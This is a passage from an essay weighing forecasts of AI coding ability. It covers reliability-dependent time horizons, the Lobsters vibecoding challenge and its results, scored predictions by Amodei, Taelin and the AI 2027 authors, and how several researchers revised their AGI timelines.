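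People who expect rapid progress now make a similar distinction. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026 models will have a 50%-reliability time horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. At 90% reliability, it forecasts a horizon closer to hours or days. A prediction that leaves out the required reliability could therefore be right at one level and wrong by a factor of thousands at the other.

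### Knowledge that isn't on the internet

A commenter under Ruthenis's post gave a somewhat different reason for doubt. Anyone who builds a new system or company accumulates many connected facts about who does what, how the software fits together and which constraints apply. None of this is on the internet, so a model has to get it from the text it is given. The commenter expects models to struggle more as this knowledge grows, "now and forever".

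This is close to Naur's objection, and it usefully specifies where failures should occur. But "struggle" could mean anything from a few extra mistakes to complete failure, and "forever" could never be confirmed. The reasoning also has a gap, because a company could train a model further on its own records, which would put the knowledge in the model's parameters. To test the claim, somebody could give agents and newly hired programmers the same material and ask them to make changes that depend on 5, 20 and 80 connected private facts. If the agents' success fell no faster than the programmers' as the number of facts rose, that would undermine the claim. Snowflake's results already count against a strong version of it, and the low scores in SWE-CoWork support a weaker one.

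Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, also predicts a permanent limit, but a much higher one. He thinks that language models will never scale to superintelligence, "not soon, not ever", whatever training or tools people add. One example of what he thinks they will never do is found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. That task is clear, but a model could fail at it and still do every programming job that people do.

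### The Lobsters challenge

In *Lobsters Vibecoding Challenge*, MostAwesomeDude set out to refute the claim that chatbots can develop any software. Lobsters is a discussion site for programmers, and vibecoding means having a model write the code from prompts. Entrants had until 1 March 2026 and had to show their chat logs. They could give the model any background material except a finished solution.

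| Task | Organiser's estimate | Entries posted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up a Brainfuck interpreter by a given method | 2 working days | 3 | One C grade, two not graded |
| Port a small compiler to a language that can produce a self-contained program | 5 working days | 0 | – |
| Find out what an old speed puzzle was, then solve it as fast as possible in Python | 4 working days | 1 | Not graded |

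An entry made with GPT-5.2 Pro earned the C grade. It worked on all four test programs and was about as fast as the existing interpreter. A second entry, made mostly with Claude Opus 4.5, was faster than the organiser's own target on one test program but broke on a large text adventure, and it was too long to earn a grade. The third didn't compile. The entry for the Python puzzle came with a claim of enormous speed gains, but the organiser couldn't build it as submitted, and after he repaired the build, it read its input too slowly. He solved all three tasks himself and gave himself a B for each.

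In *Activating Two Trap Cards at Once*, MostAwesomeDude (2026) explains the results with Naur's idea of a theory. He says that a person has to understand part of the program's theory to know what to ask for, and that a model picks up the style of code without the theory behind it. He also lists the traps he used to make his own theory hard to recover, including understatement and many links.

The challenge's final result shows very little. The organiser chose the tasks, competed and judged. The entrants made little effort. One spent about an hour and another started from a phone. The general trend also already implied that most entries would fail. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours. On METR's curve, with the same slope as in the earlier example, a model with that horizon has a 27% chance of finishing a 16-hour task.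 For a model with a 40-hour horizon the chance is 69%, so repeating the challenge with today's models would be much more informative. A repeat would need new tasks, since the organiser has published his solutions.

His broader claim is that chatbots will "never be able to produce working code by mere dint of reinforcement learning". The entry graded C was working code, so the claim holds only if "mere dint" excludes the way that model learned. His own solution shows how hard it is to write "bug-free" code. It mishandled `[--]`, which subtracts two from a cell until it reaches zero and so never stops if the number is odd. He needed two more rounds of changes to fix it.

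He followed up with five more tasks in *Vibecoding Challenge 2* (2026). One of them required solving an open research problem, so skilled people were not known to be able to do it. Nobody posted code that he could review.

### Dates that optimists missed

Optimists have the same duty to name dates and accept the results. *2025 in AI predictions* found that most of the forecasts it could score had overestimated progress, though people who make striking short-term predictions tend to be the ones who expect striking progress. Three of the forecasts it lists concern programming or something close to it:

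| Forecaster | Forecast | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | AI writes 90% of the code | September 2025 | False in the relevant sense |
| Victor Taelin, a programmer | An AI proves theorems in a proof assistant as well as he does | End of 2025 | False |
| Julian Schrittwieser | Models can work by themselves for a full eight-hour day | Mid-2026 | Right, at 50% reliability |

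The first two verdicts come from the list. The third follows from METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, although the confidence interval went as low as five hours.

Amodei's forecast has the same kind of fault as "bug-free", because he didn't say whose code he meant or whether to count lines. A line count would include a lot of unneeded text. Taelin did better, because he offered to bet up to $100,000 and gave a test, which he summed up as "codes like Taelin". During 2025 he also said that AGI was more likely than not to come in 2026. The list includes this new date but no comment on the old one.

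*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from April 2025, gave a rough median of 2028 for a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task a company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. Later in 2025, Eli Lifland, a co-author, put the median for an automated coder at May 2031. The scenario's forecast of how much AI would speed up research received a low grade. In a comment on Second Thoughts, a co-author attributed the grade mostly to a lower estimate of how large that speedup is, and only partly to slower growth. Even a numerical forecast is hard to score if nobody can measure the starting point.

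In 2026, the errors have often been in the other direction. The forecaster who expected a 24-hour time horizon by December had also predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), the run of new theorems seemed to refute that prediction, but a closer look showed that the result was more ambiguous than the forecaster had assumed.

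### Who has changed their mind

80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reports that Andrej Karpathy, a well-known programmer and AI researcher, called AI agents "slop" in October 2025. Two months later he was calling them "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession". He had changed his mind about how useful the agents already were, but not necessarily about his guess that AGI was about a decade away.

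In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. A major reason for the change was how fast AI had advanced in mathematics.

Ruthenis predicted that this kind of generalisation would fail. Mathematics gives a model quick and certain feedback, but AI research does so only partly. A computer can measure whether a change lowers a model's loss, but it can't easily determine which of a hundred expensive experiments is worth running. If Dwarkesh Patel is right, models should soon get better at choosing experiments as well as running them.

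The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a debate published by Dwarkesh Patel that November, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself beyond the level of any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. In 2025 he had argued that if AI revenue kept growing at its rate at the time, AI could plausibly do all remote work within ten years, but he gave this only about a 30% chance because growth might slow down. His November figures are compatible with that view, so the year's theorems don't seem to have changed his mind much.

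Dwarkesh Patel and Erdil disagree less about programming than their predicted dates suggest. AI could match the best AI researchers in 2028, as Patel expects, without the runaway improvement that Erdil thinks unlikely. It could also do most programming long before it automates every other kind of work. Testing who is right about programming would require them to make predictions about a specific programming task.

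At the end of 2025, Marcus still predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027. He said language models and agents remained unreliable, and thought many people would agree that scaling had reached diminishing returns. By his own count, 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 had come true, but that record would be more persuasive if an independent judge had scored it.

In 2025, Dwarkesh Patel gave 2028 as his median date for AI to do his small business's taxes as well as a competent manager could in a week. The AI would have to find receipts on different websites, email people for missing invoices, fill in the form and send it to the tax authority. Although the task isn't programming, this is one of the more usable forecasts because it defines the work and the human standard the AI must meet. It still lacks a judge, a budget and an acceptable rate of mistakes. It also tests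 the commenter's worry directly, because most of the information the AI needs is scattered across one company's accounts and inboxes.
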